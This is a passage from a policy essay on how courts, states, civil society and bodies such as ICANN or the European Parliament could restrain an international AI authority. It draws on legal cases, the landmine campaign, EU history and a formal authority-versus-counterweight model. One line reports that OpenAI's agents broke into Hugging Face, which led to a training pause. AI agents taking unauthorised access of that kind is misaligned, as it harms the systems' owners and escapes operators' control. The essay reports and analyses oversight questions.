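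The US Supreme Court ruled for the villagers by seven votes to one (Kim 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*). *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (Perkins and Pei 2019) describes the decision as a reversal of decades of precedent. The villagers still lost, because lower courts dismissed their case again in 2020 and 2021 on the grounds that the conduct at issue had taken place in India rather than the United States.

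The Supreme Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can grant more immunity than the 1945 law. Governments creating an AI authority could therefore shield it from such suits, or give up its immunity for certain claims.

European judges have used immunity to put pressure on international organisations. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights let Germany protect the European Space Agency from a lawsuit by two workers, partly because they had other ways to pursue their claims. Kingsbury and colleagues think this approach encourages organisations to offer their own remedies. But in 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity from a lawsuit by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though the UN had given them no alternative. The pressure is weakest on the organisation responsible for international security, and governments would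 probably present an AI authority as a security organisation.

### Challenge inspections

A review body can also stop an abuse before it happens. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for challenge inspections, which let any member demand a search of any place in another member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the country to be inspected at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The Executive Council of 41 member states has 12 hours after receiving the request to cancel the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Cancelling requires a three-quarters majority of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

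The inspection therefore goes ahead unless most of the Council objects, so the accused country cannot block it with the support of only a few allies. The country can still protect sensitive equipment and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose alternatives to full access. Afterwards the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and if so may make it pay some of the cost. An AI treaty could use similar rules to let inspectors check a training run without copying the model weights.

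No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to Bashar al-Assad's government. Many of the attacks took place after Syria joined the convention in 2013. Instead of requesting a challenge inspection, members sent fact-finding missions and later authorised investigators to name those responsible.

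A government may have good reasons not to request an inspection. A request could reveal what its spies know, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass it. The accused country could also demand an inspection in return. Other procedures can settle less serious disputes. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the organisation that oversees the convention has dealt successfully with a range of shortcomings through informal clarifications, technical help and Council decisions that set specific targets.

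No government has requested an inspection, so the Council has never had to decide whether to stop one, and there is no evidence of how well its check on inspectors works. The lack of requests is a clearer warning against relying on governments to accuse one another. An AI authority would probably need routine inspections that began automatically, for example when a training run passed a certain size. Its members could then stop an abusive inspection by a supermajority vote, but no government would have to take the diplomatic risk of starting a legitimate one.

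### Does Kadi refute the theory?

Kadi was a foreigner whom the Security Council had linked to al-Qaida, and no one mobilised on his behalf. The British and French governments were among his opponents in court. The judges ruled in his favour, and the EU's institutions complied even though the court had no police of its own. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Acemoglu's claim about mobilised people.

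But the judges did have organised power behind them. EU governments and companies depended on a common legal system, and they would have risked far more by defying its highest court than by releasing one man's assets. Complying also meant giving up little, because the 2008 judgment let the EU freeze the money again after a better procedure. And Kadi could afford lawyers for more than a decade, which most people on a sanctions list could not.

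Europe's courts are strong partly because earlier generations fought for constitutional government, as Acemoglu and Robinson could point out. But they could use this argument to dismiss any successful court as a counterexample, since some past struggle lies behind almost every legal system. The EU's legal order also owes much to judges, lawyers and businesses who used its courts for decades with little public attention.

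Kadi supports a narrower version of the theory. Rules need people who are able and willing to enforce them, but those people may be officials and bankers doing their ordinary jobs rather than a crowd. The case gives little reason to think a new tribunal could restrain an AI authority by itself, because it would lack the half century of obedience that the Court of Justice could rely on.

### What a court for an AI authority would need

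The court would need the power to hear cases brought by companies and individuals as well as states. Only states can bring disputes before the ICJ, and only against other states, so neither a laboratory nor the authority could be a party. The treaty would also have to prevent the authority from claiming immunity in its own court. Long, non-renewable terms would make judges less dependent on the governments that chose them. The treaty would also have to stop a single member from blocking appointments, as the United States has done at the WTO.

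Judges would need access to secret evidence and specialists who could understand it. The authority might claim that a model could help design a pathogen but refuse to reveal the test, because publishing it would spread the danger. The 2013 *Kadi* judgment suggests a procedure in which the judges see the evidence and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, they may give the laboratory a summary and take into account that it could not answer in full. If the authority withholds the evidence without good reason, the judges decide on the basis of what the laboratory has seen.

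The court would also have to be much faster. Kadi spent almost 11 years on the UN's list, and a laboratory cut off from new chips could fall far behind in a single year. The authority could act at once in an emergency if its order expired after, say, 60 days unless a judge renewed it. A dangerous system might then be released because the court missed the deadline, so judges would need the power to extend an order briefly while they finished the case.

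Enforcing the court's rulings would be harder. Member states could pass laws that made them binding on chipmakers, cloud companies and the banks that held the authority's money. A company could then safely ignore an unlawful order to stop deliveries. Those laws would rely on existing legal systems, as the *Kadi* judgment did, so they would work only in countries whose governments obeyed their own courts.

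Locked chips would need a different safeguard. Engineers could divide the signing key so that a shutdown command required the agreement of several holders, including the court. If the chips stopped whenever a licence expired, the court would instead need the power to issue a temporary licence itself, at least for existing uses such as hospitals and banks. Corrupt judges could use that power to keep a harmful system running.

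None of these arrangements would work against an authority that no longer needed outside suppliers, money or keys.

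## Organised citizens as the counterweight

"Transnational civil society" is political scientists' term for the campaigns, professional networks, unions and other non-government groups that act across borders. To serve as the counterweight to an international AI authority, these groups would have to solve their own collective action problems and be able to punish the authority for abusing its power.

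### Is there a global society?

Many groups meet the first condition. Amnesty International has coordinated members in several countries since the 1960s, and global federations bring together national unions from the same industry. The second is harder to meet. People can put pressure on a state by voting, striking or refusing to pay taxes, but an AI authority would probably hold no elections, employ few people and tax nobody directly.

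*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) argues that there is no global public that could control international bodies as voters control a government. No law defines who would belong to it. Being affected by a decision cannot be the test, because anyone who buys petrol would then have a right to take part in meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Few people feel they belong to such a public either. In surveys of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world.

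A public can form in response to power, as Tilly found in Britain. An AI authority whose decisions mattered might create its own public in the same way. But the British state taxed and conscripted people all over the country, whereas the authority would deal mostly with laboratories and data centres. Most people would feel its effects only indirectly and might not know whom to blame.

### Seven kinds of accountability

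Grant and Keohane define accountability as the right to hold someone to a standard, judge whether they have met it and punish them if they have not. In their delegation model, this right belongs to those who granted the power, and in their participation model, it belongs to those the power affects. World Bank officials can therefore say that they answer to governments while campaigners answer to nobody. Campaigners can reply that the Bank does not answer to the people its projects displace.

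The table lists the seven mechanisms that Grant and Keohane find in world politics. The last column applies them to an AI authority, which their article does not discuss.

| Mechanism | Who can impose a cost | What citizens' groups could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials, on their subordinates | Very little |
| Supervisory | Member states | Lobby their governments |
| Fiscal | Funders | Ask parliaments to withhold money |
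| Legal | Courts | Sue, if the treaty allows it |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Boycott companies that help the authority |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Persuade scientific bodies to stop cooperating |
| Public reputational | Other organisations and the public | Publicise mistakes and abuses |

The first four depend mainly on delegation, so citizens' groups need a government, funder or court to act for them. The groups can use the last three more directly, but these might have little effect on an AI authority. Consumer campaigns hurt Nike in the 1990s because it sold shoes to the people who were angry about its suppliers' factories. An authority that sold nothing to the public would have no customers to lose. A bad reputation would do more damage to an authority that relied on voluntary cooperation than to one that could turn off chips.

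Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are already more accountable than most other powerful bodies, though mainly to powerful states. They also warn that "those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves", which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's view of society.

### The Narmada dam and the World Bank

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river and its canals. The reservoir threatened the homes of more than 100,000 people. Villagers and activists formed the Narmada Bachao Andolan, or Save the Narmada Movement, which organised marches, hunger strikes and refusals to leave. Environmental groups in Washington, Tokyo and several European capitals took up its case with the governments that fund the Bank.

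The Bank commissioned an independent review in 1991. The following year the reviewers found that plans for resettlement and environmental protection were badly deficient, and they advised the Bank to step back from the project. Its directors voted to continue, but India would lose the rest of the loan if it failed to meet certain conditions. In March 1993 India gave up the remaining money.

Campaigners then asked the US Congress to make new funding for the World Bank conditional on reform. Barney Frank, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, pressed the Bank to release more information and create an independent body to hear complaints. The Bank's directors established the Inspection Panel in September 1993.

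Two or more people who think a World Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Bank's directors decide whether to allow an investigation and how to respond to its findings. The panel cannot stop a project or award compensation, but it can make a project harder to defend. Its first case concerned Arun III, a planned hydroelectric dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995.

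Villagers who had no vote at the Bank had helped to change its rules by solving a collective action problem locally and finding allies who could threaten the Bank's budget. But India finished the dam with other money, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it in 2017. The campaign was more successful against the Bank than against the Indian government. Grant and Keohane suspect that the criticism made the Bank reluctant to finance large dams even where they would do good. Public pressure might similarly make an AI authority refuse safe projects to avoid blame.

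### The landmine ban

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and within five years it had more than 1,000 member groups. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. His invitation bypassed the usual UN disarmament talks, where any government could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban. Campaigners have since published an annual report on how well governments comply, which gives them a continuing role in enforcement.

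The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had persuaded these neighbouring countries that they might need the mines. The campaign against mines had made them shameful, but shame mattered less once governments thought their survival was at stake. Governments that see frontier AI as essential to their security might resist a similar campaign from the start.

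The landmine campaign shows how citizens can create an international rule, but a counterweight would have to restrain the body that enforces one. The campaign's annual reports could be a useful model for this if an AI authority had to publish enough for outsiders to check its work.

### Who gets into the room

Many international organisations now let outsiders attend meetings, submit evidence or help carry out projects. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, measured this access in 298 bodies belonging to 50 organisations between 1950 and 2010. They chose the 50 by stratified random sampling from a list of 182, so that small regional organisations would appear alongside famous ones such as the UN. Their data cover companies as well as campaign groups, and measure formal rules rather than actual attendance or influence.

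The researchers scored each arrangement on how much outsiders could do and how many kinds of outsider could take part. They added the two scores and weighted the total by how permanent the access was and how firmly the rules guaranteed it. Access was low until 1990 and grew strongly afterwards. Almost three-quarters of the growth came from existing bodies changing their rules. Even so, 86 bodies remained entirely closed in 2010, including the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund.

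Tallberg and colleagues found little evidence that protesters forced these bodies open, although the corridor theory might suggest they did. Protests peaked around 2000, about a decade after access began to expand quickly. These bodies opened mainly when they needed outsiders to monitor compliance or deliver projects, and when more of their members were democracies. The number of non-government groups also grew later than access did, which suggests that groups organised partly because these bodies had begun to admit them.

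Human rights bodies were the most open in 2010, while finance and security bodies were the least open. Bodies that monitored and enforced compliance were more open than those that made decisions. An AI authority would fall into both the open and the closed groups, because it would want tips from engineers about hidden training runs but governments would probably treat it as a security organisation. In the study's statistical model, the estimated reduction in openness from security work was about twice the increase from a need for monitoring. An authority that included China and Russia would also have fewer democratic members to argue for openness. Citizens might therefore be able to report a violation to the authority but have no say in what it did next.

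### Power to dismiss the directors

Outsiders have much stronger rights at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Until 2016 it did some of this work under a contract with the US government. When the contract ended, people involved in ICANN wanted another way to restrain its board, so they created the Empowered Community, an association of five groups. The groups represent regional registries of internet addresses, managers of country domains such as .uk, people and companies with an interest in generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments.

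According to ICANN's *Empowered Community*, the association's nine powers include rejecting budgets, removing individual directors and recalling the entire board. Californian law makes these powers enforceable. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* explains that rejecting a budget requires the support of four of the five groups, with no more than one objection. To challenge a decision, a group must first quickly find a second group to support it.

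In June 2026 the users' group, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), tried to reject a change to ICANN's bylaws that would postpone reviews of ICANN's accountability. ALAC warned in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that nine years could pass between these reviews. Eight days after the petition began, the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) recorded that no other group had supported the petition.

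Intellectual property interests responded that most of them shared ALAC's concerns in principle but opposed challenging the board at that time, according to ICANN's *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*. The address registries' group asked its regional communities for their views on the petition and received no support for it, according to ASO's *Follow up notice to the RIR community* (2026). A similar petition by ALAC had failed in 2025.

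The powers are still real. According to ICANN's records, four of the groups approved changes to its most protected bylaws in July 2026, while governments abstained. The changes could not have taken effect without that approval. The board may also avoid some decisions because it expects a challenge, although nobody can count how often this happens.

Another dispute began in 2019, when a private equity firm agreed to buy the organisation that runs the .org domain, which many charities use. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* noted that the Empowered Community had no direct power to approve or reject such a transfer. Informal pressure succeeded instead, with a state official behind it, when ICANN's board blocked the sale in 2020 after charities protested and California's attorney general objected.

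A similar association could have a legal right to dismiss the head of an AI authority. The treaty would have to give the association access to a court, since the authority would not automatically be subject to a law like California's. The treaty would also have to specify whether AI companies could belong to the association. Domain businesses have a voice in ICANN's association, and AI companies with enough votes in an equivalent one could use it to weaken their own regulator.

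### Objections to relying on campaigners

Nobody elects most campaign groups. Grant and Keohane point out that activists usually start these groups themselves and answer formally to few people besides members and donors. Campaign groups can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage installation, with 5,000 tons of oil on board. The campaign seriously damaged Shell's reputation, and Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount of oil.

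In the corridor theory, however, society can restrain a ruler without a mandate, as long as it is able to act. Campaigners also have no police, and if they exaggerate too often, journalists and other groups stop believing them. Grant and Keohane accept that weak groups therefore pose little danger, but they worry about groups whose reputations survive false claims. Unions can better answer the charge that they are self-appointed, because many elect their leaders.

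Money is a more serious problem, because groups from poor countries often cannot afford to attend meetings in Geneva or New York. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026), calls for a trust fund to pay for them to take part in UN talks on AI. The fund would help them attend, but they would then depend on its donors.

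Some governments also prevent their citizens from organising. China puts foreign non-government groups under police supervision and allows no independent trade unions. Russia can prosecute people for working with organisations it labels "undesirable". In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a way around such barriers called the boomerang pattern. Groups that cannot influence their own government send information to allies abroad, who press other governments and international organisations to act. Somebody inside the country must still risk collecting the information, which would be especially difficult at a secret AI laboratory.

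Access to meetings can also be an empty concession if outsiders have no vote. An organisation may invite its critics, listen politely and change nothing. But the critics can use what they learn there to campaign at home, where they may have votes.

### Pressure through national governments

Citizens could influence an AI authority indirectly by making their own government restrain it, just as the Narmada campaigners used the US Congress to restrain the World Bank.

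The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that this could amount to democratic control. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that citizens have trouble controlling foreign policy even in established democracies. The issues are complicated and remote from daily life, so political leaders and officials usually decide them. Shortly before Congress voted on a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico in 1993, most Americans in one poll did not know their representative's position. Dahl expected citizens' control to weaken further when governments passed decisions to an international organisation. He thought such organisations might still be worth having, but that people should weigh the loss of democracy against their benefits.

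An international authority dilutes voters' control in two ways, by lengthening the chain of delegation and by sharing its board among many countries. Suppose that three links connect voters to the head of a national regulator, through parliament and a minister, and that each link preserves 80 per cent of their influence. Voters then keep about 51 per cent. An international authority adds a fourth link, the government's delegate on its board, which reduces the figure to 41 per cent. If the board has 35 equal members, each country's voters have one thirty-fifth of that, or about 1.2 per cent. The percentages are invented, but sharing the board dilutes control far more than lengthening the chain. Some dilution is fair, since people in the other 34 countries have as good a claim to be heard.

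Moravcsik defended the European Union (EU) against critics such as Dahl in *In Defence of the "Democratic Deficit"* (2002). He argued that they compared the EU with an ideal democracy instead of a real one. Real democracies also give central banks, courts and expert agencies some independence from voters. He added that the EU had a small budget and no police force of its own, needed broad agreement for important decisions, and answered to elected governments and a directly elected parliament.

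His defence would suit an AI authority that only inspected laboratories, but it would be much weaker for one that controlled the world's chips, because such an authority would have far more coercive power and probably no elected parliament.

Both arguments concern chains of control that begin with voters. In a despotic member state, the chain fails at the start because citizens cannot dismiss the government that appoints the delegate. Varieties of Democracy estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. Voters in democracies might speak up for some of them, but Grant and Keohane warn that democratic governments favour their own citizens over outsiders. Rich countries are also more likely to be democratic, so relying on national elections could widen the gap between rich and poor. Even in democracies, governments may use a treaty to escape control at home.

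### AI campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Civil society has an official place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and campaign groups. At the Dialogue's first session in July 2026, she and Bogantes Zamora led the work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, report that their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international AI panel while a UN advisory body was preparing its recommendations. They say the proposal informed that body's report, which led to the present scientific panel. Others had made similar proposals, so it is hard to know how much theirs mattered.

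Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital governance in Geneva, argues that the UN can bring every country together and lend legitimacy to their plans, but that repeating a principle does not give the UN the ability to govern. A seat at the Dialogue is therefore a chance to persuade governments, but it carries no power to punish them or any authority they might create.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the clearest demand. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched it at the UN in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to prohibit everywhere and how to enforce the limits. Their suggestions included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that can copy themselves without human approval. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement, and they faced no obvious penalty for missing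 the deadline. The landmine campaigners had also set a demanding goal, but in their case a government had offered to host the treaty signing.

AI company employees have more direct leverage, because their employers need them. In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026, people from companies building frontier AI asked the US government to help develop tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

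The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is a collective action problem. The laboratories might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any one that slowed down alone would fall behind.

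The signatories were not defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI offered to contribute to the work. The employees also asked a government to acquire new tools, which would strengthen the state's side of the balance, but they did not say who should restrain the people using them.

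An earlier letter that year came closer to resistance. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Employees have sometimes won such disputes. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

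The most powerful threat AI employees have made helped to defeat an attempt at oversight. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. The employees organised quickly and made a credible threat, which is what society must do under the theory. But many of them stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, and they used their power against the body that was supposed to restrain the company's management.

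### Could citizens make an authority pay?

An AI authority that only gave advice or set standards would depend on its reputation. Scientists could refuse to serve on its committees, and campaigners could publicise errors in its tests. If companies and governments stopped trusting its advice, they could ignore it. Citizens would therefore have more influence over this kind of authority than over any with stronger powers, which they would have more reason to fear.

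Inspectors would need technical staff and information from inside laboratories. If inspectors stole secrets or singled out one country's companies, employees could refuse to work for them or give them information, or could tell journalists. However, refusing all cooperation would also protect any laboratory that was hiding something dangerous. Employees would do less harm if they refused to help with a particular abuse but kept reporting safety violations. They would need legal protection to do this, especially from governments that treated inspection reports as state secrets.

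Under licensing, the authority would still depend on governments to enforce its decisions, so voters and campaigners could press ministers to refuse. Such pressure, like a lawsuit in a national court, would work best in countries with laboratories or chip companies. Kenyan campaigners would need allies in the United States, the Netherlands or Taiwan, much as the Narmada villagers needed allies in Washington.

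If the authority controlled locked chips, organised workers could still obstruct it by refusing to make or maintain them. In July 2024, thousands of workers at Samsung Electronics, one of the world's largest chipmakers, went on strike over pay, but the company said production continued without disruption, which suggests that obstruction would be difficult. A strike over another country's access to AI would be harder to organise, since the strikers would lose wages to protect people they had never met.

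## Whether authority and counterweight would grow together

The Red Queen effect would operate above the state if an international AI authority and the governments and citizens acting as its counterweight each grew stronger in response to the other. In the formal model, however, this happens only if neither side starts too far ahead, so much depends on their initial strengths.

### Three starting points

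The worked example for a single country can illustrate the problem if s is the authority's capacity to make and enforce rules on AI, and x is the capacity of whoever restrains it. The two compete for control over how the world uses advanced AI. The thresholds, depreciation and investment costs stay the same, so investment costs are slightly lower for the authority than for the counterweight. The starting positions are invented, and Acemoglu and Robinson do not apply their model to international bodies.

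| Situation | Start (x, s) | Benefit of extra capacity | Counterweight's investment | Authority's investment | End (x, s) | Authority's chance of winning at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authority facing its member states | (0.8, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | (0.48, 0) | 13.5% |
| Authority with control of compute, facing citizens' groups alone | (0.05, 0.7) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0.5) | 87.5% |
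| The same authority facing states and citizens together | (0.65, 0.7) | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.55 | (1, 1) | 50% |

The new authority loses all its capacity after half a unit of time, because its first unit of investment would cost 0.65, including the surcharge for starting small, and would be worth only 0.25. The states then let their capacity to supervise it decline, because there is nothing left to supervise.

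If the governments strong enough to restrain an authority were running it, as the United States and China might, citizens' groups would face it alone. The groups' first unit of investment would cost 0.67 and be worth only 0.35, so they would give up. The authority would become despotic but would also weaken, from 0.7 to 0.5, because nobody would be challenging it. When states and citizens oppose the authority together, the contest is close, and both sides grow to the maximum.

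The same three starts lead to the same kinds of outcome with the cost and luck functions from Acemoglu and Robinson's own simulation if the prize is worth 1, but their simulation sets it at 0.6. By their equations, even perfectly matched sides would decline at that value, because the last unit of upkeep would cost 0.65 and return 0.6. A race therefore needs a large enough prize, and an authority that only published reports might never give anyone a reason to build a strong organisation to watch it.

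### What a single counterweight hides

Suppose that states contribute 0.6 of the joint counterweight of 0.65 and citizens contribute 0.05. The citizens then make no difference to the outcome, because the states would keep up with the authority without them. Against an authority at 0.7, the counterweight has to start slightly above 0.31 to keep up. If it starts lower, it may grow for a while, but the authority's lower costs gradually widen the gap until the counterweight stops investing. The citizens' 0.05 would change the outcome only if the states contributed between about 0.26 and 0.31.

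Adding the states' and citizens' figures together also assumes that both groups want the same thing. If states with 0.4 of the 0.6 were content with the authority, the other states and the citizens would have only 0.25 between them, and the authority would become despotic even if the contented states did nothing to help it.

The final score of 1 also doesn't show who gained. The growth might all be in governments' power, and they might use what they had learned about monitoring AI to watch their own citizens. Adding citizens' power to that of states can also understate what citizens do. The Narmada campaigners had little direct power over the World Bank, but they persuaded the US Congress to use its much greater power. Citizens may matter more for influencing how states use their power than for the small amount they add to it.

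### Two weak beginners

An authority could also start with few powers and face equally weak citizens' groups, while governments paid little attention to either. If both begin at 0.05, they grow together in the basic model, as a state and society starting from zero do.

Acemoglu and Robinson's threshold version, in which the marginal cost of investment is higher for the weaker side and lower for the stronger side, is less encouraging. If the authority starts with a capacity of 0.1 and the citizens with 0.05, both might have a starting marginal cost of 0.8 before this adjustment, twice the authority's cost in the example. Extra capacity is worth 0.95 to each. The citizens' marginal cost starts at 0.85, and they invest just enough to keep their capacity constant. The authority's starts at 0.75, and its capacity grows. The gap then widens, and the citizens' capacity falls to zero in less than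 one unit of time. At the original cost of 0.4, the citizens would have kept up.

The case in which organising is hard seems more realistic for citizens' groups, which have to raise money every year, while an authority can rely on a treaty and a budget. But Tallberg and colleagues found some evidence against it, because the number of non-government groups grew after international organisations began admitting them. An authority that opened its meetings might therefore make organising easier, whereas the threshold version assumes its growth makes organising harder.

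### The European Union

The closest thing to a race between authority and counterweight above the state has taken place in the European Union. The EU began as the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded by treaty in 1951. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could tax coal and steel companies directly, fine them and issue binding decisions. The treaty also set up a court, a council of ministers, and an assembly of national parliamentarians that could dismiss the High Authority.

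Governments agreed to this largely because of Germany. As Alter and Steinberg explain in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007), Germany's neighbours feared that it would dominate steel again and leave them without enough. An international body already controlled industry in the Ruhr, but by 1949 the United States clearly planned to free Germany from most such oversight. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the Community to keep German industry from returning to sole German control.

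#### Strong powers and dependence on governments

The High Authority had been strong only when governments cooperated, and its legal powers were not enough in its first serious crisis. In the late 1950s, even coal from the Ruhr, the most competitive in Europe, piled up unsold. According to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*, governments turned to their own tax, customs and trade measures and rejected what they saw as intervention. In May 1959 they refused to let the High Authority declare a "manifest crisis", which would have allowed it to set production quotas.

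However, it did not wither as the new authority in the model does. The European Commission took over its work in 1967, and in 1980 governments let the Commission impose quotas on steel.

#### Parliament and the Court

The assembly became the European Parliament, which voters have elected directly since 1979. Some of its power came from treaties and some from its own initiative. The European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 1)* describes how in 1981 Parliament began voting on each incoming Commission, although no treaty provided for it. Governments accepted the practice in 1983 and wrote it into the Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993. Parliament then added public hearings for each proposed commissioner, over the objections of the outgoing Commission president, Jacques Delors.

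The European Court of Justice strengthened both authority and its counterweight. In 1963 it ruled that a Dutch transport company could rely on the European treaty in a national court, and a year later that European law prevailed over national law. Those rulings made European rules harder for governments to ignore, and they let companies and individuals use European law without waiting for a government to act for them.

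#### The resignation of 1999

Parliament and the Commission had been allies against governments, but the historian Piers Ludlow describes growing suspicion between them in the 1990s. In August 1998 the Belgian press reported embezzlement at the Commission. Parliament refused to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996. In January 1999 it voted down a motion to dismiss the whole Commission, as the political scientist Didier Georgakakis recounts, but five independent experts began an investigation.

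Parliament chose the experts and set their task, while the Commission did little more than agree to share the cost. The experts reported on 15 March that it was becoming difficult to find "anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility", and the Commission resigned within hours.

Party rivalry had as much to do with this as principle. According to the European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 2)*, many Socialists defended the Commission because the commissioners under attack were mostly Socialists. Germany's Christian Democrats had no commissioner to protect, and Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, later said the matter would have been settled at once if they had had one. Division within the counterweight helped it to act here, whereas society in the formal model has a single aim.

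Parliament gained from the resignation. The next Commission president, Romano Prodi, promised to consider seriously whether to ask for the resignation of any commissioner who lost Parliament's confidence. In 2004 Parliament approved a new Commission only after two governments had replaced their nominees. The European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 3)* also quotes officials who thought the reforms weakened the Commission. One said some colleagues would rather drop projects than go through the new financial controls.

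Over the longer term, though, both institutions have gained power. The Commission can now fine large internet companies, and in 2020 governments let it borrow up to €750 billion to help members recover from the pandemic. Parliament shares in making most European laws, but it had only a limited say over that borrowing. This looks like a Red Queen effect over 70 years, with long pauses and some gains by only one side.

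But politicians, judges and officials mostly drove it, not voters. Turnout in European elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to just under 50 per cent in 1999, three months after Parliament's greatest success. A sceptic could compare these politicians, judges and officials to Enkidu, who was created to restrain Gilgamesh but joined him, and say that they just happen to have stayed independent enough to restrain one another.

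#### Enforcement through member states

The Union still has no police force that can compel a government. National officials collect its customs duties and apply most of its rules, which national courts enforce. Hungary refused to pay a €200 million fine that the Court imposed in 2024 for breaking asylum law, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds owed to Hungary. This gave the fine some force, but only because Hungary wanted the funds. An AI authority could withhold chips in a similar way, and unlike the Commission, it might be able to do so without help from national officials.

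#### What does not transfer

The most important difference is that the Union admits only democracies. Spain asked for talks in 1962, under Franco, but could join only in 1986, after it had become a democracy. A directly elected parliament requires free elections in every member state, and courts can enforce common rules only if governments obey their own judges. An AI authority would need China to take part, and China has neither free national elections nor independent courts. The authority could let an assembly of democratic countries dismiss its leaders, but China would have little reason to accept leaders whom only other countries could remove.

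The founding bargain would also be hard to repeat. West Germany had the industry its neighbours feared, but it had lost a war, and sharing authority over coal and steel was a way to escape occupation controls and become an equal. The United States and China, which have the AI industries that others fear, are not under occupation and so lack this incentive to share authority.

The European Parliament also had nearly half a century to develop, from the treaty of 1951 to the Commission's resignation in 1999, and its weakness did limited harm while the Community mostly governed trade, farming and heavy industry. If AI keeps advancing as quickly as it has in recent years, an authority could become very powerful long before an assembly developed similar habits and confidence.

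### Catastrophe and emergency powers

Governments that reject an AI authority in ordinary times might create one quickly after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House research paper, argues that rapid progress may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too severe. In a crisis, authority is temporarily concentrated in a few officials or experts, who can overcome opposition that would normally block them. The opportunity ends when attention shifts or the old interests regain their influence.

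The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their example of a productive crisis. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to respond. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. Poorer countries had little influence over those rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too. Emergency action can therefore strengthen an authority while excluding people who might have restrained it.

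COVID-19 killed far more people but produced much less. Governments disputed its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had no enforcement powers. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the later Pandemic Agreement leaves important guidance non-binding or missing. An AI disaster could easily have a similar outcome, especially if the United States and China each held the other responsible.

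If a disaster did strengthen an AI authority, the effect would depend on the earlier balance between the authority and its counterweight, as it does for a country. In the worked example, a sudden gain of 0.3 would rescue the new authority that was weakening in the face of its member states. But if an authority at 0.7 had been growing alongside a counterweight at 0.45, the same gain would make it despotic.

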